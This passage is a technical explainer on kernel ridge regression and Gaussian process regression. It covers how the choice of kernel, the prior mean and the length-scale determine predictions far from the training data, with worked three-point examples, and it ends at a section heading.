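# How the Choice of Kernel Decides What Kernel Ridge and Gaussian Process Regression Predict Away from the Training Data

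## What do kernel ridge regression and Gaussian process regression compute?

Regression estimates an unknown function from a limited number of its values. Given outputs y₁, …, yₙ measured at training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the task is to make a prediction f(x) at a new input x. This is interpolation if x lies among the training inputs and extrapolation if x lies outside the region they cover. Kernel ridge regression and Gaussian process regression are two widely used methods that predict by weighting the training points with a similarity function, the kernel. Both have other names, including kriging and spline smoothing. They start from quite different assumptions, but George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba showed in 1970 that they produce the same curve.

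Infinitely many curves pass exactly through the three noise-free points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), including y = x, y = x + sin(πx) and y = x + 5x(x − 1)(x − 2). A method that returns one curve needs some basis for choosing it over the others. In kernel ridge regression and Gaussian process regression, the kernel provides that basis.

### Kernels and the kernel matrix

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number: how strongly the value at one input informs the value at the other. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also known as the RBF or squared exponential kernel:

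k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when its two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length-scale ℓ sets how fast it falls. With ℓ = 1, the similarity is 0.61 for inputs one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three.

The kernel matrix K contains these numbers for every pair of training inputs, with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j. For the three points above and ℓ = 1, its rows are (1, 0.61, 0.14), (0.61, 1, 0.61) and (0.14, 0.61, 1).

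A similarity score k is a kernel if it is symmetric and the sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, whatever the inputs and whatever the coefficients c. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) give this standard definition in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. The sum cannot be negative if k(x, x′) is the covariance between two random quantities f(x) and f(x′), because it is then the variance of c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ). People have proposed tanh(a + b x·x′) as a kernel modelled on neural networks, but Rasmussen and Williams (2006) point out in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* that it does not meet the definition.

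### Kernel ridge regression: the least-penalised curve

Kernel ridge regression looks for the function f that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

The first term is the squared error at the training points. The second term penalizes the function's norm ‖f‖, and the ridge parameter λ > 0 sets the weight of that penalty.

Hold one argument of the kernel fixed at some point z. What remains, k(·, z), is an ordinary function of one input: a slice of the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel the slice is a bump over z. Now take all weighted sums of slices, f = Σⱼ cⱼ k(·, zⱼ), together with the limits of such sums. These functions make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, and the squared norm of such a sum is

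‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

So the kernel determines which functions are available and how heavily each is penalized. For example, on one-dimensional inputs, the slices of the linear kernel k(x, x′) = s² x·x′ are straight lines through the origin, so only such lines are available. The line f(x) = wx has squared norm w²/s², and the method reduces to ordinary ridge regression, which penalizes steep slopes more than shallow ones.

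*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the monograph, gives the Gaussian kernel's penalty as an integral over all frequencies ω, in which the squared strength of each frequency in f has a weight proportional to exp(ℓ²ω²/2). Fast wiggles are therefore penalized heavily. With ℓ = 1, a component at ω = 4 is penalized about 1,800 times as much as an equally strong one at ω = 1. The result also implies that the square of every function in this space has a finite integral over the whole real line. The function y = x does not meet this condition, so it is not in the space, although functions in the space can approximate it as closely as one likes over a finite stretch.

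The search runs over an infinite-dimensional space, yet it comes down to n linear equations. The argument needs one fact, the reproducing property: the value of any f in the space at a point x equals the inner product of f with the slice k(·, x). Split a candidate f into two parts, a weighted sum g of the slices over the training inputs and a remainder h orthogonal to all those slices. By the reproducing property h(xᵢ) is the inner product of h with k(·, xᵢ), which is zero. The remainder thus changes no fitted value and leaves the misfit alone, while it adds ‖h‖² to the penalty. The best function has no such remainder, and so it must have the form

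f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

with one coefficient αᵢ per training point. Putting this back into the objective turns it into |y − Kα|² + λ αᵀKα, where y and α are the columns of outputs and coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero gives K(K + λI)α = Ky, with I the identity matrix, and the solution is

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

A larger λ gives a smoother curve that fits the points less closely. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the function with the smallest norm among all those that pass exactly through the data. This limit suits the three noise-free points. With the Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 1, the coefficients are roughly −0.17, −0.19 and 2.14, which give two shallow negative bumps over x = 0 and x = 1 and one tall positive bump over x = 2. Between the points, the curve stays near the line y = x, with values of 0.37 at x = 0.5 and 1.66 at x = 1.5.

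With λ = 0, the formula requires K to be invertible. The linear kernel on three points gives a K that isn't, because every row is a multiple of the same row. A very small positive λ, which practitioners call jitter, avoids this problem, and taking the limit as λ goes to 0 gives an exact answer.

### Gaussian process regression: a prior over functions

The second method, Gaussian process regression, starts from a probability distribution over functions. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two functions specify it completely: the prior mean m(x), which is the average value at x before any data arrive, and the covariance function k(x, x′), which is a kernel. Choosing the kernel means choosing which functions are plausible before seeing the data. If k is Gaussian, typical draws vary slowly and smoothly when the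 length-scale is long and wiggle when it is short.

The data then narrow this distribution. In their chapter *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams describe the noise-free case as drawing functions from the prior and rejecting any that miss a data point. The remaining functions are samples from the posterior distribution. The rejections would never end in practice, but because the distributions are Gaussian, we can compute the posterior exactly without sampling.

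Suppose each output is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², and set the prior mean to zero for the moment. Write kₓ for the column of similarities k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ) between the new input and the training inputs. Try to guess f(x) with a weighted sum of the outputs, wᵀy. Under the prior, the expected squared error of that guess is

k(x, x) − 2wᵀkₓ + wᵀ(K + σ²I)w

and the weights that minimise it are w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ. For jointly Gaussian variables the best weighted sum is also the conditional mean, and the error that remains is the conditional variance. That gives both formulas at once:

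posterior mean: f̄(x) = kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

posterior variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ

If the prior mean m(x) is not zero, the method subtracts it from the training outputs and adds it back to the prediction. The posterior mean is then m(x) + kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m), where the vector m contains the prior mean at each training input.

The first term of the variance, k(x, x), is the variance of f(x) before seeing the data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The variance of a new noisy measurement at x is larger by σ². At x = 1.5, halfway between two of the three example points, the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 gives a prediction of 1.66 with a variance of 0.018, or a standard deviation of 0.13.

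The variance formula does not contain the outputs y, so the standard deviation at x = 1.5 would still be 0.13 if the three measured values had been 5, −3 and 40. This is a property of Gaussian distributions, and the stated uncertainty is reliable only if the assumed kernel and noise are right. Kanagawa and colleagues warn in their 2025 monograph that these assumptions are usually wrong in practice and that the uncertainty can then be badly calibrated, which is why users commonly tune the kernel to the observed outputs first.

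### One curve, two readings

With zero prior mean, the Gaussian process posterior mean is kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y. If α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y, this equals Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), which is the kernel ridge predictor with λ = σ². The two methods therefore give the same function for every dataset. (Many texts divide the misfit term by n, and the condition is then λ = σ²/n.) The noise variance has the same effect as the smoothness penalty, so the more noise a modeller assumes in the measurements, the smoother the fitted curve.

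Gaussian process regression gives a variance as well as a curve, while kernel ridge regression normally gives only the curve. The 2018 review remarks that leaving out the error bar can be deliberate, since the user may not want to assume the Gaussian noise it would require. The variance formula still has a meaning for kernel ridge regression. With noise-free data, the posterior standard deviation at x is both the root-mean-square error over random functions drawn from the Gaussian process and the largest error the least-norm curve can make at x when the true function is fixed and has an RKHS norm of at most 1.

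Another mismatch between the two methods has misled people into thinking their agreement is a coincidence. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, a random draw from the Gaussian process is rougher than the functions in the RKHS and falls outside it with probability one. The posterior mean always lies inside the RKHS because it is a finite sum of kernel slices.

### What a sum of slices can do

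Written out for the three points, the prediction with the Gaussian kernel is

f(x) = −0.17 k(x, 0) − 0.19 k(x, 1) + 2.14 k(x, 2)

The training data determine the three coefficients, which are the same for every x, so the prediction changes with x only through the slices. If every slice is a bump that decays to zero away from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean there. If every slice is a straight line, their weighted sum is also a straight line, however many training points there are. The training outputs affect only the coefficients, so they cannot add any shape that is not a weighted sum of the slices.

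For this reason, Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook*, an online guide to choosing kernels, that the choice of kernel "determines almost all the generalization properties" of a Gaussian process model. He says this is why two Gaussian process software packages deliberately have no default kernel.

The standard kernels differ in the shape of their slices. In the table, r is the distance between x and x′, and any of the formulas can be multiplied by a positive constant to set the overall size of the variation.

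| Kernel | k(x, x′) | Shape of a slice |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | s² | A flat line |
| Linear | s² x·x′ | A straight line through the origin |
| Polynomial | (x·x′ + c)^q | A polynomial of degree at most q |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2ℓ²) | A smooth bump that dies away very fast |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | exp(−r/ℓ) | A peak with a sharp corner at the top |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ) | A rounded bump with longer tails than the Gaussian |
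| Periodic | exp(−2 sin²(πr/p)/ℓ²) | A wave that repeats exactly with period p |

The Matérn kernels form a family with a smoothness parameter ν. Their general formula involves a Bessel function, but it reduces to the simple expressions above when ν is a half-integer. A larger ν gives smoother functions. A random function from the family has j derivatives, in the sense that Rasmussen and Williams use, exactly when ν > j. As ν goes to infinity, the kernel approaches the Gaussian kernel, whose random functions have derivatives of every order. Michael Stein has argued that such extreme smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family instead, but the Gaussian kernel remains the usual choice. A random function with a Gaussian kernel of length-scale ℓ crosses zero going upward on average 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of input, or about once every six units when ℓ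 = 1.

A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference x − x′ between its two inputs. The constant, Gaussian, Matérn and periodic kernels are stationary, and the linear and polynomial kernels are not. If we shift the example's three inputs to 10, 11 and 12 and keep the outputs 0, 1 and 2, a Gaussian-kernel fit shifts with the data and keeps its shape. The linear kernel can no longer fit the points, because its lines must all pass through the origin. The best such line has a slope of 0.096 and predicts about 1 at all three inputs.

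A stationary kernel also has the same prior variance k(x, x) everywhere. The linear kernel's prior variance is s²x², so the model's uncertainty before training grows as x moves away from zero. A polynomial kernel's prior variance grows even faster, and for that reason Rasmussen and Williams call the kernel "a rather strange choice" for regression.

The sum of two kernels is a kernel, and so is their product. If two independent random functions have kernels k₁ and k₂, their sum has the kernel k₁ + k₂. Adding a constant kernel to a linear one lets the line miss the origin, which is all that the shifted example needed, and multiplying two linear kernels gives a kernel for quadratic functions. Researchers have also built kernels for inputs that are not numbers, such as text strings, graphs and molecules. Very wide neural networks trained by gradient descent have a kernel too, called the neural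 tangent kernel.

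## Why does a Gaussian-kernel prediction return to a constant?

The three example points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a straight line, but the Gaussian-kernel curve through them, with ℓ = 1, rises to 2 and then falls almost to zero over the next three units. The outputs don't cause the fall, and even three thousand points on the same line would only delay it.

### The proof, on three points

The prediction f̄(x) is the prior mean m(x) plus the sum Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), whose weights are the same for every x. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest training input. Each similarity k(x, xᵢ) is then at most exp(−d²/2ℓ²), and so

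|f̄(x) − m(x)| ≤ exp(−d²/2ℓ²) · Σᵢ |αᵢ|

The sum on the right is a fixed number and the factor in front of it goes to zero, so the prediction goes to the prior mean. Noise or a ridge parameter changes the weights, but the same reasoning holds.

In the three-point example, with ℓ = 1 and a prior mean of zero, the absolute values of the weights add to 2.51. At x = 5, three units past the last point, the bound is 0.028 and the prediction is 0.024.

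The variance also returns to a constant, its prior value. The data reduce the prior variance by kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ, which contains the similarities twice and so shrinks like exp(−d²/ℓ²). *Regression* describes the same effect on a plot, where the error bars settle at the prior standard deviation if the x-axis extends far enough. Because of the doubled exponent, the variance returns to its prior value sooner than the mean does. At x = 4, the data still affect the prediction, which is 0.29, while the variance is already at 97% of its prior value.

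Both results follow more directly from the fact that jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. When k(x, xᵢ) is nearly zero for every training input xᵢ, f(x) is nearly independent of the data, so the measurements barely change its distribution.

The Matérn-1/2 kernel, exp(−r/ℓ), gives an even simpler formula. For any x beyond the last training input, which is 2, the similarity to each training point splits into a product:

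exp(−(x − xᵢ)/ℓ) = exp(−(x − 2)/ℓ) · exp(−(2 − xᵢ)/ℓ)

The first factor, exp(−(x − 2)/ℓ), is common to every term of the sum, and the remaining factors add up to the prediction at x = 2, which is 2. So beyond the data f̄(x) = 2·exp(−(x − 2)/ℓ). The outputs at 0 and 1 do not affect this forecast. If they had been 7 and −3, it would be the same and would still turn downward at the last point.

| x | The line y = x | Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 1 | Its standard deviation | Matérn-1/2, ℓ = 1 |
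|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.27 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.985 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

"Away from the data" here means many length-scales from the nearest training point, so it can include the gap between two training points. *Bandwidth Selection for Gaussian Kernel Ridge Regression via Jacobian Control* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2022) shows kernel ridge curves with too short a length-scale that pass through every observation and drop towards zero in the gaps. In the three-point example with ℓ = 0.1, the prediction at x = 1.5 is about 0.00001, although the neighbouring observations are 1 and 2. With a very long length-scale, the prediction returns to the constant only much farther from the data.

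### Which constant?

The prediction returns to zero only because the prior mean is zero. Suppose we record the same three measurements on a scale whose origin lies 100 units lower, so that the outputs are 100, 101 and 102. With a prior mean of zero and ℓ = 1, the fitted curve passes through all three points and then predicts 59 at x = 3, 13 at x = 4 and 1 at x = 5. Shifting the origin should make no difference, but here it turns a mild decline into a steep one.

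The usual remedy is to centre the outputs by subtracting their average before fitting and adding it back to the predictions. The original three outputs average 1. After centring, the predictions at x = 3, 4 and 5 are 1.69, 1.16 and 1.01. They still return to a constant, which is now 1.

A second cure is to let the model estimate the offset, by adding a constant kernel with variance c to the Gaussian one. The new kernel is k(x, x′) + c. Far away, the Gaussian part of each slice vanishes and the constant part does not, so the prediction goes to c Σᵢ αᵢ. Call this limit b. The equations for the weights then read Kα + b1 = y, where 1 is a column of ones, and this gives α = K⁻¹(y − b1). Adding up the weights and solving for b leaves

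b = 1ᵀK⁻¹y / (1ᵀK⁻¹1 + 1/c)

In the example, 1ᵀK⁻¹y and 1ᵀK⁻¹1 both happen to equal 1.775. A constant kernel with variance c = 1 therefore gives a limit of 1.775/2.775, or 0.64. With c = 10 the limit is 0.95, and as c goes to infinity, which expresses complete ignorance about the offset, it becomes 1. With noisy data, K + σ²I replaces K throughout. *Regression* derives the general form of the infinite-c limit and warns against approximating it with a huge c, because the entries of the kernel matrix become so large that the numerical computation fails.

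The estimated offset equals the training average in this example only because the example is symmetric. The formula is a weighted average of the outputs, with weights set by the kernel, which here are 0.55, −0.11 and 0.55. If the outputs were 0, 3 and 0, their average would be 1, but the estimated offset would be −0.33. The estimate falls below all three outputs because the function is assumed to be smooth. A high value between two lower ones then looks like the top of a hump with the lower values on its sides, so the base level should be lower still.

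The two fixes also differ in the uncertainty they give. Centring treats the average as the known level of the function, so the standard deviation returns to 1 far from the data. Estimating the offset adds a term to the variance. Far from the data this term equals 1/(1ᵀK⁻¹1), which is 0.56 here, so the standard deviation settles at 1.25. Duvenaud thinks it is usually a good idea to fit a constant mean to the data by optimisation, which again treats the fitted value as known.

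If the user does none of this, the result depends on the software. The user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, *Gaussian Processes*, says the prior mean is zero when normalize_y is False, the default, and the mean of the training data when it is True. The guide also explains that multiplying a Gaussian kernel by a constant kernel scales the size of the variation, and the prediction still returns to the old prior mean, whereas adding a constant kernel changes the mean. In a thread on the Julia language's forum, *How to understand GP extrapolation shape*, someone fits a Matérn-5/2 kernel to thirty points of log x between 1 and 2, extends the plot to 5, and asks why the curve turns down after 2 and levels off at zero. The answer was that the package, AbstractGPs, uses a zero prior mean if the user supplies none.

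Estimating the constant has long been standard in geostatistics, where the method is called ordinary kriging. *Ordinary kriging VS kriging with a linear trend*, an example from an Octave Forge toolbox, describes ordinary kriging's extrapolation as "mean reverting" and plots it beside a version with a linear trend, which continues the data's rise.

### Stationarity is not the cause

It is tempting to blame the return on stationarity, since the Gaussian and Matérn kernels are both stationary. Stationarity does impose a limit, but a weaker one. By the reproducing property, a prediction f(x) is the inner product of f with the slice at x, and an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. This gives, for every kernel,

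|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √k(x, x)

For a stationary kernel, k(x, x) is the same everywhere, so the prediction stays within a fixed band however far x is from the data. In the example, ‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y = 4.09 and the band is ±2.02, so the fitted curve can't reach 3 at x = 3 or anywhere else. No stationary kernel can continue a line indefinitely; doing so requires a non-stationary part, such as a linear kernel.

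A curve can stay inside a band without settling down, though. Whether it settles depends on how the kernel spreads its variance over frequencies. Bochner's theorem, which Rasmussen and Williams quote from Stein, states that the continuous stationary kernels are exactly the functions of the form

k(τ) = ∫ cos(ωτ) dμ(ω)

where τ = x − x′ and μ is a finite positive measure that is symmetric about zero. The measure can be read as a recipe for the random functions in the prior: add up waves of all frequencies, with random heights and phases, and let μ fix how much variance each frequency receives. If μ has a density, that density is the kernel's spectral density. For the Gaussian kernel it is a bell curve, proportional to exp(−ℓ²ω²/2). For Matérn-1/2 it is proportional to 1/(1 + ℓ²ω²), which has much heavier tails.

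By the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, k(τ) goes to zero as τ grows if μ has an ordinary density. To prove this, consider first a density that is flat between two frequencies a and b and zero elsewhere. The integral of cos(ωτ) over that block is (sin bτ − sin aτ)/τ, which is at most 2/|τ| in size and so goes to zero. Any other density can be approximated by finitely many flat blocks, with an error whose total area ε is as small as we like. Since a cosine never exceeds 1 in size, that error changes k(τ) by at most ε at any distance. Physically, the waves are all in step at τ = 0 and drift out of step with distance until they cancel.

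The lemma establishes that the kernel decays to zero, but not how fast or in what shape. If μ spreads its mass evenly over the frequencies from −1 to 1, the kernel is sin(τ)/τ, and predictions oscillate around the prior mean as they approach it. For someone who wants the trend to last longer, one reply in the Julia thread suggests a kernel whose spectral density has an infinitely tall spike with finite area at frequency zero. Such a kernel still decays to zero, but it might fall off like 1/√τ, in which case the distance must grow a hundredfold for the kernel to shrink tenfold.

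A kernel does not decay when μ puts some of its mass on a single frequency, and so has no density there, because nothing cancels the wave at that frequency. The constant kernel has all its mass at ω = 0, and cos(0·τ) is 1 at every distance. The cosine kernel cos(λτ) has half its mass at λ and half at −λ, as Dette and Zhigljavsky (2021) note in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem*. The periodic kernel has its mass on zero and on the multiples of 2π/p.

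With period p = 4 and ℓ = 1, the periodic kernel's prediction passes through all three points, as the Gaussian kernel's does. It then predicts 0.60 at x = 3, 0 at x = 4, 1 at x = 5 and 2 at x = 6, and repeats this cycle forever instead of returning to a constant. The standard deviation at 4, 5 and 6 is zero because, under this prior, the function's values there must equal the measured ones one period earlier.

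Dette and Zhigljavsky prove the counterpart of this for kernel ridge regression. Their result covers very smooth stationary kernels, such as the Gaussian, whose spectral measure μ is fully determined by its moments (the averages of ω, ω², ω³ and so on). For these kernels, the space of available functions contains the non-zero constants if and only if μ has mass at frequency 0, even if the inputs come only from a short interval. For the Gaussian kernel, the proof uses the fact that every finite sum of slices vanishes at infinity (they credit a version of this argument to Karvonen). So does any limit of such sums, because the inequality above implies that a function with a small norm is small at all inputs at once. The functions in the space are also analytic, so their values on any interval fix them everywhere. A function equal to a non-zero constant on the interval would equal it on the whole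 line and could not vanish at infinity. The ridge penalty for an exact offset is therefore infinite. Adding a constant kernel of variance c reduces it to b²/c for an offset of b, so a larger c moves the limit in the example from 0.64 towards 1.

A kernel doesn't have to be stationary for its predictions to return to a constant, either. Rasmussen and Williams derive a non-stationary kernel from a network of Gaussian bumps whose random positions cluster around the origin. This kernel is a Gaussian kernel multiplied by a factor that shrinks as either input moves away from zero. Far from the origin, its predictions go to the prior mean. Unlike with a stationary kernel, the prior variance k(x, x) also goes to zero there, so the predictive variance is close to zero both before and after the model is fitted to data.

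### Random Fourier features keep oscillating

A widely used shortcut changes the spectrum without changing much near the data. Exact Gaussian process regression takes time proportional to n³ for n training points. Random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced, avoid this by replacing the integral over frequencies with an average over M random ones, as *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) sets out:

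k̃(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ cos(ωₘτ)

The frequencies ωₘ come from the kernel's spectral density, and the regression becomes a linear model with 2M weights, one for each sine and cosine. This reduces the computation to the order of nM². *Sparse Spectrum Gaussian Process Regression* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2010) describes the step as replacing the spectrum with a set of Dirac deltas, or spikes. Its plots show that 50 random frequencies approximate the Gaussian kernel more closely than 10.

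A kernel whose spectrum is a finite set of spikes doesn't decay to zero, however many spikes there are. Far from τ = 0 the M cosines have unrelated phases, and their average has a typical size of 1/√(2M), which is 0.22 with 10 frequencies and 0.1 with 50. The prediction therefore keeps fluctuating too. Averaged over all inputs, its root-mean-square distance from the prior mean is √(yᵀK̃⁻¹y / 2M), where K̃ is the approximate kernel matrix. If K̃ is close to the exact K, this distance is about 0.2 with 50 frequencies in the three-point example, and it would take 5,000 frequencies to reduce it to 0.02. With the exact Gaussian kernel, the prediction is already down to 0.02 at x = 5 and 0.0007 at x = 6.

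The stated uncertainty is worse affected. With M frequencies, n noise-free measurements remove a fraction n/(2M) of the prior variance, averaged over all inputs. Three points with 50 frequencies therefore remove 3%, which is harmless. A hundred points remove all of it, because 100 exact measurements determine the model's 100 weights. The standard deviation is then zero at every input, even a million units from the nearest measurement.

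Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues address the objection that a sum of periodic functions is itself periodic. They answer that the period is usually orders of magnitude longer than the range of the inputs. (If the frequencies have no common base, the sum never repeats exactly, but it comes arbitrarily close to repeating.) A period that long keeps copies of the training data from turning up nearby, but it doesn't prevent the wobble, which begins as soon as the exact kernel has decayed to nearly zero.

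Gal and Turner (2015), in *Improving the Gaussian Process Sparse Spectrum Approximation*, list the periodicity as a theoretical limitation. Their remedy gives each frequency a spread instead of a single value, which replaces the spikes in the spectrum with bumps and multiplies each cosine by an envelope that decays to zero. They tested this on a reconstructed series of solar irradiance from which they had removed five segments of 20 values. On the missing segments, the exact Gaussian-kernel process had a root-mean-square error of 0.50, and the version with spread-out frequencies had 0.41. Random features had 0.65 with 50 frequencies and 0.76 with 500, although the 500 fitted the remaining data best, with an error of 0.04. The experiment is only indirect evidence about extrapolation, because the gaps lie inside the series and the 500-frequency run kept its settings fixed while the exact process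 learned a length-scale of 4. Still, Gal and Turner report that random features seemed to overfit with high frequencies and with high confidence, which is what one would expect from a model with too few weights for its data.

Just outside the training interval, a prediction made of finitely many frequencies can grow rapidly instead of only oscillating. When several frequencies lie closer together than one over the length of the interval, combinations of their waves become almost indistinguishable from polynomials, which grow quickly past the edges. *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (Zhang, 2026) bounds the resulting error. Suppose the true signal and the fitted model each have at most M frequencies and the training interval is [−1, 1]. Then, for δ up to 1, the squared error summed over the two strips of width δ on either side is at most (1 + M√δ)·exp(O(M√δ)) times the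 mean squared error inside. The exponent can't be improved by more than a constant factor. With 100 frequencies, M√δ equals 10 when each strip is a two-hundredth of the interval's length. The bound covers the worst case over all fitting procedures. A ridge penalty guards against that case by keeping ‖f‖ small, which keeps the band that confines the prediction narrow.

### Ignorance or a forecast

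At x = 5 the Gaussian-kernel fit gives 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.00, which can be read as a statement of ignorance. The similarity to every measurement is nearly zero, so the measurements have almost no bearing on f(5), and the model returns to the level and spread that the analyst chose at the start. Allerbo and Jörnsten similarly call zero the "default value" of kernel ridge regression. Returning to a default also has a practical benefit, because the prediction stays within the band of ±2.02, whereas the cubic y = x + 5x(x − 1)(x − 2), which fits the three points just as well, reaches 305 at x = 5.

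The predictive distribution at x = 5 is Gaussian with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 1, which gives a probability of about one in three million that f(5) is 5 or more. That seems too low to reflect mere ignorance of whether the function keeps rising, since it has risen by one unit per unit of input at every measured step. The probability is this low because of the prior variance. Multiplying the kernel by 100 leaves the noise-free mean prediction unchanged, but it raises the standard deviation at x = 5 to 10 and the probability to 31%.

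So it matters where the prior mean and variance came from. In one dimension the Matérn-1/2 kernel is the covariance of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which physicists introduced in 1930 to model the velocity of a particle in Brownian motion. Drag slows the particle, so its expected velocity really does return to zero, and 2·exp(−(x − 2)/ℓ) is the right forecast. The concentration of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, a standard test series that Gal and Turner also use, has no such drag pulling it back to its average over the record. A forecast that returned to that average would be an artefact of the kernel, and one that returned to zero would be an artefact of the software's default mean. Users of kernel ridge regression are the most likely to be misled by either artefact, because the method normally gives them the curve without a standard deviation to show how uncertain it is.

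## How soon does the return begin, and is the stated uncertainty right?

With ℓ = 1, the three-point prediction has fallen to 0.29 only two units past the last measurement. The Gaussian kernel depends on distance only through the ratio r/ℓ, so a longer length-scale delays the return. With ℓ = 10 and everything else unchanged, the same formulas give these values:

| x | The line y = x | Prediction, ℓ = 10 | Its standard deviation |
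|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.97 | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.71 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.98 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.62 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The curve follows the line for a few units, bends away from it, peaks at about 7.0 near x = 10.8, and then returns to zero. Plotted from 0 to 4, it would look like a straight line.

It can do this because the coefficients on the three bumps are now −0.1, −99.2 and 100.9. The last two bumps are so wide that they are almost identical, and near the data their difference is almost exactly a straight line with slope 1/ℓ², or 0.01. Multiplying that difference by about 100 gives a slope of about 1. Farther out, the difference between two neighbouring Gaussian bumps rises, peaks about one length-scale away and falls back towards zero. For long length-scales the curve approaches the shape x·exp(−x²/2ℓ²), which peaks at x = ℓ.

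The band that confines every stationary-kernel prediction has also widened, from ±2.02 to ±10.1, so the curve must leave the line before x = 10.1. Near the data, it falls short of the line by about x(x − 1)(x − 2)/2ℓ², which is 0.03 at x = 3 and 0.30 at x = 5. Duvenaud's rule of thumb is that one can't usually extrapolate more than ℓ units from the data. That is generous in this example, because eight units from the data, at x = 10, the prediction is already 30% too low for a function that keeps rising.

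### The flat limit

The prediction x·exp(−x²/2ℓ²) tends to the straight line x as ℓ grows with x fixed, because the exponential tends to 1, but it tends to 0 as x grows with ℓ fixed. A real forecast has a finite x and a finite ℓ, so it can resemble either limit. A Gaussian kernel returns to the mean when x/ℓ is large and extrapolates like a polynomial when x/ℓ is small.

As ℓ grows, the kernel becomes flat over the range of the data, so this case is called the flat limit. For noise-free data in one dimension, Driscoll and Fornberg (2002), in *Interpolation in the Limit of Increasingly Flat Radial Basis Functions*, proved that the prediction tends to the lowest-degree polynomial through every data point, so it is generally not flat. The proof requires conditions on the kernel's Taylor coefficients, which their numerical tests suggest all the standard smooth kernels meet. The weights on the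 kernel functions grow without bound in this limit, but the weighted sum converges because its large terms cancel.

The reason is visible in a series for the Gaussian kernel's random functions. Expanding the exponential gives

f(x) = exp(−x²/2ℓ²) · Σₚ zₚ (x/ℓ)ᵖ / √(p!)

where z₀, z₁, z₂, … are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A prior draw is a polynomial of infinite degree under a wide bell curve, and each extra power of x is smaller by a factor of ℓ. When ℓ is large, the least-penalised curve uses the lowest powers that will fit the data. For n points, these are the powers from 0 to n − 1.

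Polynomials are unstable outside their data, and so is a Gaussian kernel with a long length-scale. Suppose the third output in the example is 2.1 instead of 2. The limiting polynomial is then x + 0.05x(x − 1), which gives 14.5 at x = 10, where the line gave 10. With ℓ = 10, the change of 0.1 moves the prediction at x = 10 from 6.98 to 10.0, while the stated standard deviation stays at 0.22.

Kernels with limited smoothness have a different flat limit. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2023) shows that predictions from these kernels tend to splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly at the data points, and that the predictive variance also converges. For Matérn-1/2, the limit is a set of straight segments between the points and a constant beyond the last one. This agrees with the formula 2·exp(−(x − 2)/ℓ) from the previous section,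 which tends to 2 as ℓ grows. The constraints on the spline's coefficients imply that, beyond the data, the Matérn-3/2 limit continues as a straight line and the Matérn-5/2 limit as a parabola. Smoother kernels thus extrapolate with higher-degree polynomials, and the Gaussian, which is infinitely smooth, uses the highest degree the number of points allows.

The limit is more complicated when the data are noisy. The prior standard deviation of the slope is 1/ℓ when the kernel has height 1, so a long length-scale makes steep slopes implausible, and noisy data, unlike exact data, can't outweigh the prior. Barthelmé and colleagues therefore let the kernel's height grow with ℓ. The growth rate determines whether the limit is a constant, a line, a parabola or a polynomial of higher degree.

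They also show that such settings arise in practice. They generated noisy data from 0.1 sin(2πx) + x and chose the settings of a Matérn kernel by leave-one-out prediction error. With high noise, the best length-scale was very long and the fit was just the linear trend. With low noise, the length-scale was still long, but the fit also followed the sine wave. Software often misses these solutions because people add jitter, also called a nugget, to keep the computation stable. Jitter acts as assumed noise, so it limits the gain from raising the kernel's height.

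Driscoll and Fornberg found that in two dimensions the limit can depend on the kernel, and that for one popular kernel it does not exist when the points form a regular grid. According to a project page of Uppsala University's Department of Information Technology, Robert Schaback proved that Gaussian interpolation never diverges in this way.

### Does the error bar widen in time?

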